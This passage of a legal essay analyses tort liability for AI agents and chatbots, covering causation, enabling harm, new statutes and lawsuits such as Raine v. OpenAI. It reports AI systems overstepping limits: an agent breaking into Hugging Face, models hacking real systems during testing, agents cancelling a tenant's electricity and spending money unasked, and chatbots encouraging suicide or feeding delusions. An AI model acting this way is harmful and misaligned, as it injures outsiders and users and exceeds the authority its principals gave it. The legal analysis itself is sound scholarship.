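Under Yao's questions, the claim is mainly against whoever designed or deployed the agent. The landlord set a goal, cancelling the old account served it, and he had granted the agent access. But the agent affected an outsider without checking first, so this is joint planning with a missing confirmation. The proposed rule also points to the developer, and it requires less analysis, because the agent cancelled the electricity and no human act followed.

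Neither says much about the landlord, who forgot to mention that somebody still lived there. Under the contractor analogy, a user who specifies less controls less of the method and so has a better defence. That rewards users for giving vague instructions, which contribute to the harm. Yao would reduce the damages of a user who knowingly gave an agent blanket authority to make payments, but the landlord was only careless. Ordinary negligence law suits his case better, because a jury could find that a reasonable landlord would have mentioned the tenant and assign him part of the blame.

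A vaguer goal would also make it harder to tell joint planning from drift. If the landlord had said "keep the building profitable", almost anything that makes or saves money, including fraud, would connect to the goal.

Now suppose the pharmacy requires approval for each order. The technician gets 200 pop-ups a morning and clicks "approve" on all of them without reading. Taken literally, the proposed rule would treat the agent as only enabling the harm because of those clicks, even though nothing else about the patient's case has changed. If the law is stricter on performing than on enabling, a company could greatly reduce its liability by having the user make the final click.

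Yao admits that users may get used to confirmation requests and stop noticing them. Yao also would not let one broad permission given at setup cover everything an agent later does. A user who knowingly turns on an autonomous mode might recover less compensation, but only if the warning was specific and matched the risk.

The proposed rule could similarly count a click as a human act only if the screen showed what made the action dangerous and the person had a realistic chance to refuse. This fits Hart and Honoré's view that only an informed act breaks the chain of causation. A log could record what was on the screen and how many seconds passed before the click. But a pharmacist who sees "methotrexate, daily" should recognise the danger and a technician might not, so the developer's liability for identical software could depend on which of them the pharmacy assigned to use it.

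The company that keeps the log, and so controls the evidence, is often the likely defendant. Yao therefore argues that courts should hold missing or selective logs against whoever controlled them.

### Autonomy is no defence

California bars defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law, AB 316, is codified as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code and took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers the developer, the fine-tuner, the pharmacy chain and the technician.

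The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which is about right. AB 316 bars one defence but does not create a new claim, so the patient must still prove duty, breach and causation. Defendants also keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. OpenAI could not argue in a California court that it owes Hugging Face nothing because its agents acted independently, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen agents doing this. Both arguments can rest on the same facts, so courts will have to decide where the banned argument ends and the permitted one begins.

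The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version of its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, on July 7, 2026. The statement isn't binding, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects courts to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026). The taskforce concluded that a developer, a deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). Much would depend on the system's abilities, its level of autonomy, and how closely people supervised it or should have.

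Developers will probably find it harder to argue that a harmful act was unforeseeable as more incidents become public. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, so a developer whose agent breaks out of a test in 2027 will struggle to use that defence.

The taskforce treats misuse differently, comparing the developer to a knife manufacturer, who generally isn't liable for a stabbing, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The developer would be liable only in cases such as when the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or when the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the facts would have to be to establish liability.

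This contrast is similar but not identical to the one between performing and enabling. Suppose a shop owner orders an agent to email a rival's customers and falsely tell them the rival is bankrupt, and the agent does so. Under the proposed rule, the system performed the step, because the owner's order came before the output and nobody acted afterwards. If performing is enough for liability, the developer is as liable as if the agent had invented the lie. Under the English statement, this is misuse, and the developer probably owes nothing. The English result seems fairer, at least when the developer had no practical way of detecting the lie. A drafter could reach it by excluding harm that the user deliberately ordered and leaving those cases to the rules on enabling.

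The final statement also discusses some duties that a business can't escape by delegating the work. In England, a hospital owes its patients safe treatment and an employer owes its staff a safe system of work. If an AI causes harm that such a duty covers, the hospital or employer is likely to be liable even if it used the AI carefully, according to Mishcon de Reya. So if the methotrexate patient had been on an English ward, she could probably have recovered damages from the hospital without proving that anyone was careless. Where no such duty applies, strict liability for defective products would probably help only in narrow circumstances, mainly when the AI is part of a physical product. Otherwise, a victim who can't prove fault bears the loss.

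### Proposals in Congress

After the Hugging Face breach, several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. According to a summary in Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that liability would give companies more incentive to combat cyberattacks by rogue agents. The summary describes this as liability for "misuse" of the systems. "Misuse" fits a criminal directing an agent at a hospital much better than it fits agents that nobody directed, so a bill that covered only misuse might not cover the Hugging Face breach.

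Little else about the proposals was public in September. Semafor reported that AI labs and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff feedback on an unpublished bipartisan draft. Representative Ro Khanna posted a tougher plan that included criminal penalties, and Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who had already co-sponsored a 2025 bill to classify AI systems as products, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the breach and called its conduct "reckless". In tort law, recklessness is worse than negligence and can support punitive damages.

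Two House bills take other approaches. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency publish standards for securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A company in Hugging Face's position would not ordinarily receive any of the money from a government penalty. Published standards might help it more, because a plaintiff can cite a standard the defendant ignored.

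### Treating the agent as an employee

Under vicarious liability, employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employer was not careless. An obvious option is to extend this rule to AI agents, which would make OpenAI liable for its agents' break-in, just as a security firm is liable when a guard assaults someone on duty.

The English taskforce rejects the idea because one person can be vicariously liable only for another legal person's wrong, and an AI isn't a legal person. That argument may be too quick as a matter of principle, though not of current law. Mukherjee and Chang note that Roman law denied slaves legal personality but still held masters liable for the slaves' business dealings. A master who had ordered a deal was fully liable, but if the slave was managing a fund the master had set aside, the master was liable only up to its value. A spending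 limit on an AI agent could limit liability in much the same way, and Heyneman would have benefited from one.

Ramakrishnan has no difficulty with the idea that an agent could commit something like an intentional tort. If it pursues goals, it has intentions in the sense that matters. His objections concern how vicarious liability would work in practice:

- It covers only acts within the scope of the job. If an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange, neither its user nor its developer would clearly be liable.
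- It requires the agent to be working for the defendant. Once a user downloads a model and runs it at home, the model no longer acts for its developer, however carelessly the developer trained it.
- Nobody knows what a careless AI is. One could compare its error rate with that of human professionals, but if nearly all doctors come to rely on the same diagnostic model, the model can never fall below their standard.

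The third problem can also produce arbitrary results. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that wrongly identifies a mushroom as edible. If the model made up the answer, one might call it negligent. If it took the answer from a bad database, it may have behaved reasonably, and vicarious liability would fail even though the developer chose and attached the database. He argues that liability should depend on whether the *developer* behaved reasonably.

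He concedes that vicarious liability has one advantage, that it could cover harms negligence law mostly ignores. One of his examples is close to the Hugging Face breach. A model repeatedly gets into a company's database, damages nothing, and leaves the company with a large bill for investigating and protecting itself. If a person did this, it might violate the federal computer-crime statute, but the company has no remedy in tort law. The proposed rule doesn't solve this by itself either, because it requires damage to a protected interest, and someone would first have to decide whether the cost of an investigation qualifies.

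Ramakrishnan would fill the gap by extending negligence law, so that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He finds some support in a 2023 New York decision that let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who committed the fraud. The bank had reason to know that the employee was a risk. A developer's connection to its agent is even closer than the bank's to its employee, because the developer made the agent.

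### Letting the malfunction count as evidence

A new duty would not help a plaintiff who can't prove that the developer breached it. OpenAI published an unusual amount about its own failures, and most victims can't expect a developer to do that. They would need an expert to explain what the developer should have done, and many of the people qualified to explain it have worked for the big labs, own shares in them or rely on them for access to models.

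Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that a clear malfunction should be enough to get a plaintiff's case to a jury. If the plaintiff showed that the agent did something obviously wrong that injured her, the jury could infer without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The developer could still present its testing records and win. Courts already let juries infer carelessness this way in some accident cases, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The classic example is a barrel of flour that falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

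He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first is behaviour that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a person did it. The break-in at Hugging Face clearly qualifies, and the attack on the maintainer might if its claims were false and defamatory. The second is behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. This would cover the daily methotrexate, even though a person who made the same error by misreading a chart would not be committing a crime. The Davos sponsorship is less certain, because people expect an agent not to spend $31,000 unasked, but that is probably not an expectation about safety.

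When an AI system takes the harmful action itself, Ramakrishnan's doctrine is close to the sufficient-ground version of the proposed rule. Under both, the victim does not have to begin by fighting over the developer's records. But a developer that was careful can win under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, whereas it always loses under the sufficient-ground version.

That difference may grow. Inferring carelessness from a malfunction makes sense only while malfunctions usually come from carelessness. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents harm outsiders. If even the most careful developers' agents occasionally broke into other companies' systems, a break-in would be weak evidence that a particular developer had been careless. Victims would then have to bear the loss themselves,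 or the law would need a form of strict liability. OpenAI's findings suggest that agents haven't reached that point. Its ordinary safeguards made break-ins far rarer, and its monitors would have raised the alarm in time, so the July breach is still good evidence of precautions that the company could have taken.

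## When the AI system helps a person cause the harm

In most of the lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, a person took the final action, and the plaintiffs say the AI helped. The proposed rule counts help as enabling if it makes the conversion step possible, easier or more likely. This includes some help that almost nobody would want a developer to be liable for.

### Enabling, allowing and encouraging

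Philippa Foot pointed out in "The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect" (1967) that "allow" has two meanings. A person can allow something already under way to continue by not stopping it when they could, as when they leave a tap leaking. They can also allow something to happen by removing an obstacle, as when they pull out a plug and water flows. This second meaning is close to enabling, and Foot's examples include giving someone money to get back on his feet, so enabling can be active help.

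*Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014) argues that enabling harm is a separate category from doing or allowing it. Suppose a cart is rolling downhill towards a sleeping man. Whoever pushed the cart did the harm, a bystander who could have blocked it allowed the harm, and someone who kicked away a stone that would have stopped it enabled the harm. In the paper's experiments, people treated enabling differently from both doing and allowing when deciding who owed compensation. This gives some support to a rule that treats performing and enabling differently, although people's answers about simple cases can't settle what a company owes when millions of people use its product.

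In the earlier hospital example, an agent that encrypts the files itself does the harm. A model that writes the encryption program for a criminal who couldn't have written it enables the harm. If the developer's monitoring software flags the criminal's requests and nobody at the company reacts, the developer also allows the harm.

Encouragement differs because it affects a person's reasons for acting, not his means. Suppose a sacked IT worker reads in a model's reply that the hospital deserves to suffer, and he attacks it using skills and a program he already had. Hart and Honoré also distinguished giving someone a reason to act from giving him the opportunity.

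The wording of the proposed rule leaves it unclear whether "help" includes encouragement, which makes the act more likely. A drafter would have to decide, because many of the current cases are about encouragement. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, who told ChatGPT that he was about to end his life. ChatGPT replied with an approving farewell. A definition limited to practical assistance would exclude that message, which contained none.

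### What tort law says about enabling

Robert Rabin's article "Enabling Torts" (1999) gave a name to cases in which a defendant carelessly makes it easier for someone else to do harm. In a familiar example, a driver leaves the keys in a car, and a thief steals and crashes it. Another example is negligent entrustment, such as lending a car to a friend who is plainly drunk.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the predecessor of the current edition, states the general principle in section 449. If a defendant's conduct is careless because another person might respond to it in a certain way, such a response, "whether innocent, negligent, intentionally tortious, or criminal", doesn't excuse the defendant. The same reasoning underlies *Hines v. Garrett*, the case of the railway passenger.

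In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to something far more dangerous, anthrax. Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a tabloid publisher in Florida, died in October 2001 after inhaling anthrax that someone had mailed. His widow sued the federal government and a private laboratory operator, alleging that poor security had let somebody take the anthrax. The court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty of reasonable care to prevent its theft and release, even though the person who releases it commits a deliberate crime. The ruling covered only the duty, so his widow would still have had to prove carelessness and causation, but the government settled in 2011.

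The fertiliser manufacturer that escaped liability for a terrorist bombing had also supplied a dangerous ingredient. But farmers buy fertiliser every day, whereas almost nobody has a legitimate use for anthrax. Courts are wary of holding companies liable for other people's crimes when the companies were only doing ordinary business. Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement (Third) on this point, including its example that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have a valid driving licence. A judge can reject such a claim for lack of duty before a jury hears it.

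In most uses of a general-purpose chatbot, the developer is like the car dealer. But a dealer learns little about a customer's plans, while a developer may hold months of conversation with the user, which favours plaintiffs. Some tasks a model might help with, such as making biological weapons, are also closer to the anthrax example. A court could therefore sensibly find that a developer owed a duty concerning some of a model's outputs but not others.

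### Help that everyone should be able to get

Ramakrishnan uses two examples to argue against strict liability for misuse. In the first, a model teaches coding so well that a novice becomes a competent programmer, who then breaks into a crypto wallet and steals the funds. In the second, a model makes sending mass emails much faster, and a criminal uses it to spread malware to many more computers.

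The model enables the harm in both examples, as the proposed rule defines enabling, and it may well be a but-for cause too. Yet Ramakrishnan finds it highly implausible that the developer should pay just for releasing the model. The tutor gave the thief the same lessons it gives an honest student, and its developer could have prevented the theft only by making the tutor teach everyone less. If enabling harm is sufficient for liability, the developer would still have to pay for the theft.

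Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can be tailored to identify the cases in which developers should be liable for misuse. He says some people in the industry appear to believe developers should never be liable for it, a view he calls "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

Another of his examples suggests that the amount of help is not all that matters. A user truthfully tells a model that he is a lawyer researching AI liability. They discuss how a chatbot might respond to a depressed person, and the model gives him factual information that he later uses to end his life. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable, even if the lawyer would still be alive without the information. But if the model had urged the lawyer to kill himself, Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that the family should recover damages without proving fault.

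The model is a but-for cause of the death in both versions, so a test that measures only how much the model contributed can't distinguish them. They differ in whether the model did something it plainly shouldn't have done. Raising the threshold for enabling will exclude trivial help but still catch some help that was important and entirely proper.

### Four stricter thresholds

Under the proposed rule, any increase in the chance of harm is enough, so a model that saves a hacker ten minutes of searching meets the test. Negligence law and three recent bills offer stricter tests.

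**Material contribution** appears in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of several listed things, such as giving "expert-level assistance" with making a biological weapon. A contribution can be material even if the harm would have happened without it, so on causation alone this standard is probably looser than the but-for test.

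**But-for help** is the ordinary requirement in negligence. The hacker's ten minutes would fail it if he would have found the answer anyway.

**Material enabling** comes from SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill. The bill did not define "materially", but it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than the large models it covered. A model that repeated a textbook would therefore not have materially enabled the resulting harm.

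**Substantial factor** comes from New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025. Harm by an "intervening human actor" counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm", the person's action was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and reasonable design, security or safety measures could have prevented or reduced the harm.

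The table shows how each wording applies to the coding tutor, leaving aside the statutes' limits on the size and type of harm. The wordings run from loosest to strictest, but the order is approximate because nobody can say exactly how much stricter "materially" makes a wording.

| Test | What it requires of the help | The coding tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | It made the theft easier or likelier | Covered |
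| Material contribution (SB 53) | It played more than a trivial part | Probably covered |
| But-for help (negligence) | The theft would not have happened without it | Covered, unless the novice would have learned elsewhere |
| Material enabling (SB 1047) | It did more than repeat accessible information | Doubtful, since coding lessons are easy to find |
| Substantial factor (RAISE Act, 2025 version) | It was important, the misuse was foreseeable, and reasonable measures could have prevented it | Not covered if only a worse tutor would have prevented the theft |

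Only New York's sentence gives the tutor's developer a clear way to avoid liability, and that depends on whether the developer could reasonably have acted differently. This is already most of what a court considers in a negligence case. A drafter who wants a defensible threshold for enabling will therefore find it hard to keep the main attraction of the sufficient-ground version, which is that victims needn't argue about what the developer should have done.

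New York's 2026 amendments appear to have removed the sentence about human actors. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended law uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 has no such sentence.

New York's change matters less to victims than it might seem, because these laws mainly require developers to publish plans and report incidents. Under the amended RAISE Act, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 allows 15 days for ordinary reports. Starting in January 2027, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

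None of that money compensates injured people. The RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue, and SB 1047 would also have left enforcement to California's attorney general. A victim could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, arguing that a developer was careless to ignore its own published plan. The incident reports would be harder to use because New York exempts them from public disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster.

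### When is help "more likely than not" the cause?

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain fraud and 2% succeed, so there are 20 victims. A new model comes out, all the fraudsters use it, and their success rate rises to 3%. There are now 30 victims, and 10 of them, or one in three, lost money because of the model.

If no victim can tell which group she belongs to, each can show only a one-in-three chance that she would not have been defrauded without the model. A civil plaintiff normally has to prove that causation is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above one half, so all 30 lose. The developer pays nothing, even though its model increased the fraud by half.

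If the model instead raises the success rate to 5%, there are 50 victims, and it accounts for 30 of them, or three in five. Now all 50 can prove causation, including the 20 whom the fraudsters would have cheated anyway. In general, if help never spoils an attempt that would have succeeded, the share of successes due to it is

> 1 − (success rate without help ÷ success rate with help).

The share exceeds one half when the help more than doubles the success rate. Some courts have used the same doubling test in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. A court could avoid an all-or-nothing result by awarding each victim a third of her loss in the first case and three-fifths in the second. Some states do something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery.

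This assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but easier fraud probably attracts more fraudsters. Suppose attempts double to 2,000 and the success rate rises only to 3%. There are now 60 victims instead of 20, and 40 of them, or two in three, are due to the model. The formula therefore has to compare total successes, which are the success rate times the number of attempts. Neither attempts nor the success rate has to double, as long as their product does.

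An individual victim's case for causation may be stronger or weaker than the average, and the fraudster's history could matter more in court than any measurement of the model. Of those 60 victims, 30 lost money to newcomers who would never have tried without the model, so it is a but-for cause of all 30 losses. The other 30 lost money to people who were going to try anyway, and the model made the difference for only ten of those victims. A victim who can prove that her fraudster was a newcomer therefore wins on causation, while one whose fraudster had been in the business for years has only a one-in-three chance that the model made the difference.

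Ramakrishnan's email example is an extreme case of a model increasing the number of attempts. If a criminal's malware reaches 10,000 computers when it would otherwise have reached 1,000, the model accounts for nine in ten of the infections, even if each email is no more persuasive than before. Most victims could easily prove causation. But the developer has done no more than the maker of an ordinary mailing program does, so the model's high share of the infections is not enough to show that the developer should pay.

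### What controlled studies have measured

For most kinds of harm, nobody knows how often people succeed in causing it with and without AI. Researchers' most careful measurements of how much AI helps novices are in biology, where governments worry about weapons, but even these use proxies for the harm.

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together modelled a complex virology procedure. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

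In the group with AI, 5.2% of people completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and so few people finished that a significant result was very unlikely. The AI group did numerically better on four of five individual tasks. The clearest case was growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. If that difference were real, AI would account for about one in five of the AI group's successes on that task.

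In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. By the formula above, that would attribute roughly 29% of successes to the AI, well short of one half. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times as likely. At the low end, AI made success less likely, and at the high end it would account for 62% of successes, so a lawyer for either side could cite this trial.

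Studies of written and computer-based tasks have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. In a smaller trial described in Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan for a biological threat scenario scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it.

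Both results exceed the doubling threshold, but they concern answers and plans. In the laboratory trial, where people with AI had to do the work by hand, most of the advantage disappeared. However, all of these trials used models from 2025, and today's models are much more capable, so the weak laboratory result may no longer hold.

The studies compare AI with the internet. In court, a developer would rather compare its model with rival chatbots, arguing that if its model had refused, the user would have got the same help from one of them. If that argument worked, every developer could make it and none would be liable. SB 53 blocks it by excluding only information that is already public, in a substantially similar form, from a source *other than* a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). The proposed rule would need a similar provision.

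### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported their complaint as saying that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people he loved. They argue, among other things, that ChatGPT was a defective product. In October, they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules on self-harm conversations before Adam's death.

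In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI blamed the death at least partly on Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. The company said that he had broken its terms, which require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times.

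If the parents' account is accurate, ChatGPT made Adam's death more likely, so the proposed rule applies as long as encouragement counts as help. The but-for test is harder to meet, because his parents must show that he probably would have lived without ChatGPT, or without whatever OpenAI did wrong. OpenAI essentially argues from Adam's history that he was already in danger, like the fraudsters who were going to try anyway. His parents can respond with what happened in his own conversations, which is better evidence than any average.

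The New York wording would shift attention to foreseeability and prevention, where OpenAI's defence is weaker. The 100 referrals show that OpenAI tried to help, but also that its system repeatedly recognised the danger, so Adam's parents can ask why the conversations continued. His violation of the terms does little to help OpenAI, because a company that bans self-harm conversations clearly expects some users to have them. Given his age and state of mind, his own act also doesn't look free, deliberate and informed in Hart and Honoré's sense.

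Lawyers in seven related suits argue that ChatGPT's design made users psychologically dependent. In a memorandum that accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they blame features such as its memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to flatter. If they are right, it would be a mistake to look for the one message that enabled a death, because the harm built up over months.

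In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate the Raines' case with 11 others, including *First County Bank*. OpenAI supported the petition, but the Raines and the *First County Bank* plaintiffs opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 on December 1. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported the same day that families were still learning whether the law could hold the developer responsible.

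### First County Bank v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. First County Bank sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December on behalf of Adams' estate. The bank alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

Soelberg didn't need technical help to attack an 83-year-old woman. ChatGPT allegedly told him that his false beliefs were true, so a rule limited to practical help would exclude the case. That would be strange, because Ramakrishnan uses nearly the same facts as an example of a malfunction that should be enough to get a case to a jury.

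Causation is again the estate's main problem, because the estate has to show that Soelberg probably wouldn't have killed his mother if ChatGPT had challenged his delusions or stopped discussing them. People with paranoid delusions sometimes become violent without a chatbot. The estate's case is strong if the logs show that he had no suspicions about his mother until ChatGPT suggested them, which would make him like the newcomer in the fraud example, but much weaker if he already believed she was plotting against him. His act was deliberate but hardly informed, so Hart and Honoré's principle doesn't help OpenAI much.

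Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate federal suit over the same events. OpenAI argued that the suit was too similar to the state case to go ahead. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument on April 13, 2026, because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the two suits have largely the same defendants but seek compensation for different people. The ruling was procedural and didn't decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. *First County Bank* is part of the coordinated litigation in San Francisco.

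### The Florida State University shooting

The April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has led to private lawsuits and a criminal investigation. One victim's family filed an eight-count federal complaint that includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which the National Law Review calls novel in this setting. In August 2026, a survivor also sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

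OpenAI argues in its defence that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans, and negligent entrustment depends on what the defendant knew or should have known about the person it supplied. The logs will therefore be important evidence. A series of questions that each look innocent would support OpenAI, while an open statement of intent would support the families, especially if OpenAI's own systems flagged it.

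The plaintiffs can also cite *Stevens*, because a federal court applying Florida tort law follows the Florida Supreme Court. They can argue that if the anthrax laboratory owed a duty to strangers whom a murderer might kill, OpenAI did too. The obvious reply is that a chatbot is unlike anthrax, and that answering questions is closer to ordinary business. Under *Stevens*, a deliberate crime does not always end the duty, but the case doesn't establish that OpenAI owed one.

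If ChatGPT did help with the planning, it made the attack easier, which satisfies the proposed rule. Whether it also passes the but-for test depends on how one describes the harm. A man set on attacking a university might have done so without a chatbot. But if ChatGPT's answers changed when or where he attacked, they could be a but-for cause of a particular person's death, even if he would otherwise have killed someone else. Under the New York wording, the families would also have to show that OpenAI could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm, which depends on what the conversations revealed.

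OpenAI also invokes the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In October a widow suing the company told the court that the amendment doesn't protect its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She was responding to OpenAI's attempt to have her case dismissed, so the dispute is still over whether it can proceed. A judge had already rejected a similar First Amendment defense at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, which makes a companion chatbot.

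### Florida's own cases and its proposed law

The state's main civil suit is separate from the families' claims. Florida opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 after prosecutors read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. According to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*, the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while failing to address internal warnings, deceived parents and put children at risk. Florida can therefore pursue its claims about OpenAI's marketing without proving that ChatGPT enabled the shooting.

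In September, a judge sent the civil suit against OpenAI from federal court back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the state court, in Highlands County, for a temporary injunction (WLRN 2026, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*). The injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). It would restrict OpenAI before anyone has shown how much its models contributed to a particular injury, so none of the thresholds for enabling would apply.

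*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, lists the records the office wants. They include the names and roles of ChatGPT employees and organisational charts for three dates, one of which is the day of the shooting. Such records could help prosecutors work out who at OpenAI was responsible for what.

On September 8 Uthmeier also proposed a law. If an AI product "participates" in a crime, prosecutors could seek penalties from its owner, its distributor or any other company that controls it, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The law would mainly target companies with "practical control" over an AI's design, training, deployment and safety settings. Penalties could include fines, restitution to victims, court-ordered monitoring and a suspension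 of business in Florida.

FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reports that Uthmeier wants to penalize companies whose products "aid or abet" a crime. He plans to seek the law in the legislative session that begins in March. A person is normally guilty of aiding a crime only if he knows what he is helping with. Uthmeier's office had not released the full text when The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) covered the announcement, so it was unclear whether a company would need any such knowledge, or how much help would count. If "participates" means any help at all, prosecutors could charge the maker of the coding tutor.

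## How product liability differs

A patient who sues over a defective product can avoid much of the argument about how much an AI system helped. She must show that the product was defective when the company supplied it and that the defect caused her injury. Who took the harmful step can matter to causation, but it does not determine whether the product was defective.

Modern American product liability began with *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which a home power tool threw a piece of wood at its owner's head. California's highest court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable if a product it puts on the market has a defect that injures someone. The same court's *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012) repeats the reason, which is that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries, not people "who are powerless to protect themselves". The injured person need not prove that anyone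 at the factory was careless but must prove a defect, which the sufficient-ground version of the proposed rule does not require.

### Three kinds of defect

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's own design, such as a cracked bottle in a batch of good ones. A corrupted copy of a sound dosing model would qualify.
- A **design defect** is present in every copy. If the methotrexate model tends to confuse weekly and daily drugs, its design is the problem.
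- A **warning defect** is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction. The developer might know that its model is unreliable on weekly drugs and not tell the firms that build on it.

Language models blur the line between manufacturing and design defects because their answers are partly random. Suppose a model suggests the correct weekly dose 9,999 times in 10,000 and a daily dose once. The patient's lawyer would call the daily-dose answer a manufacturing defect, because the court then wouldn't weigh the model's benefits against its risks. The developer would reply that every customer got the same model and that its error rate is part of the design. The developer probably has the better argument, since it supplied a model and not a batch of separate answers.

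### Two tests for a defective design

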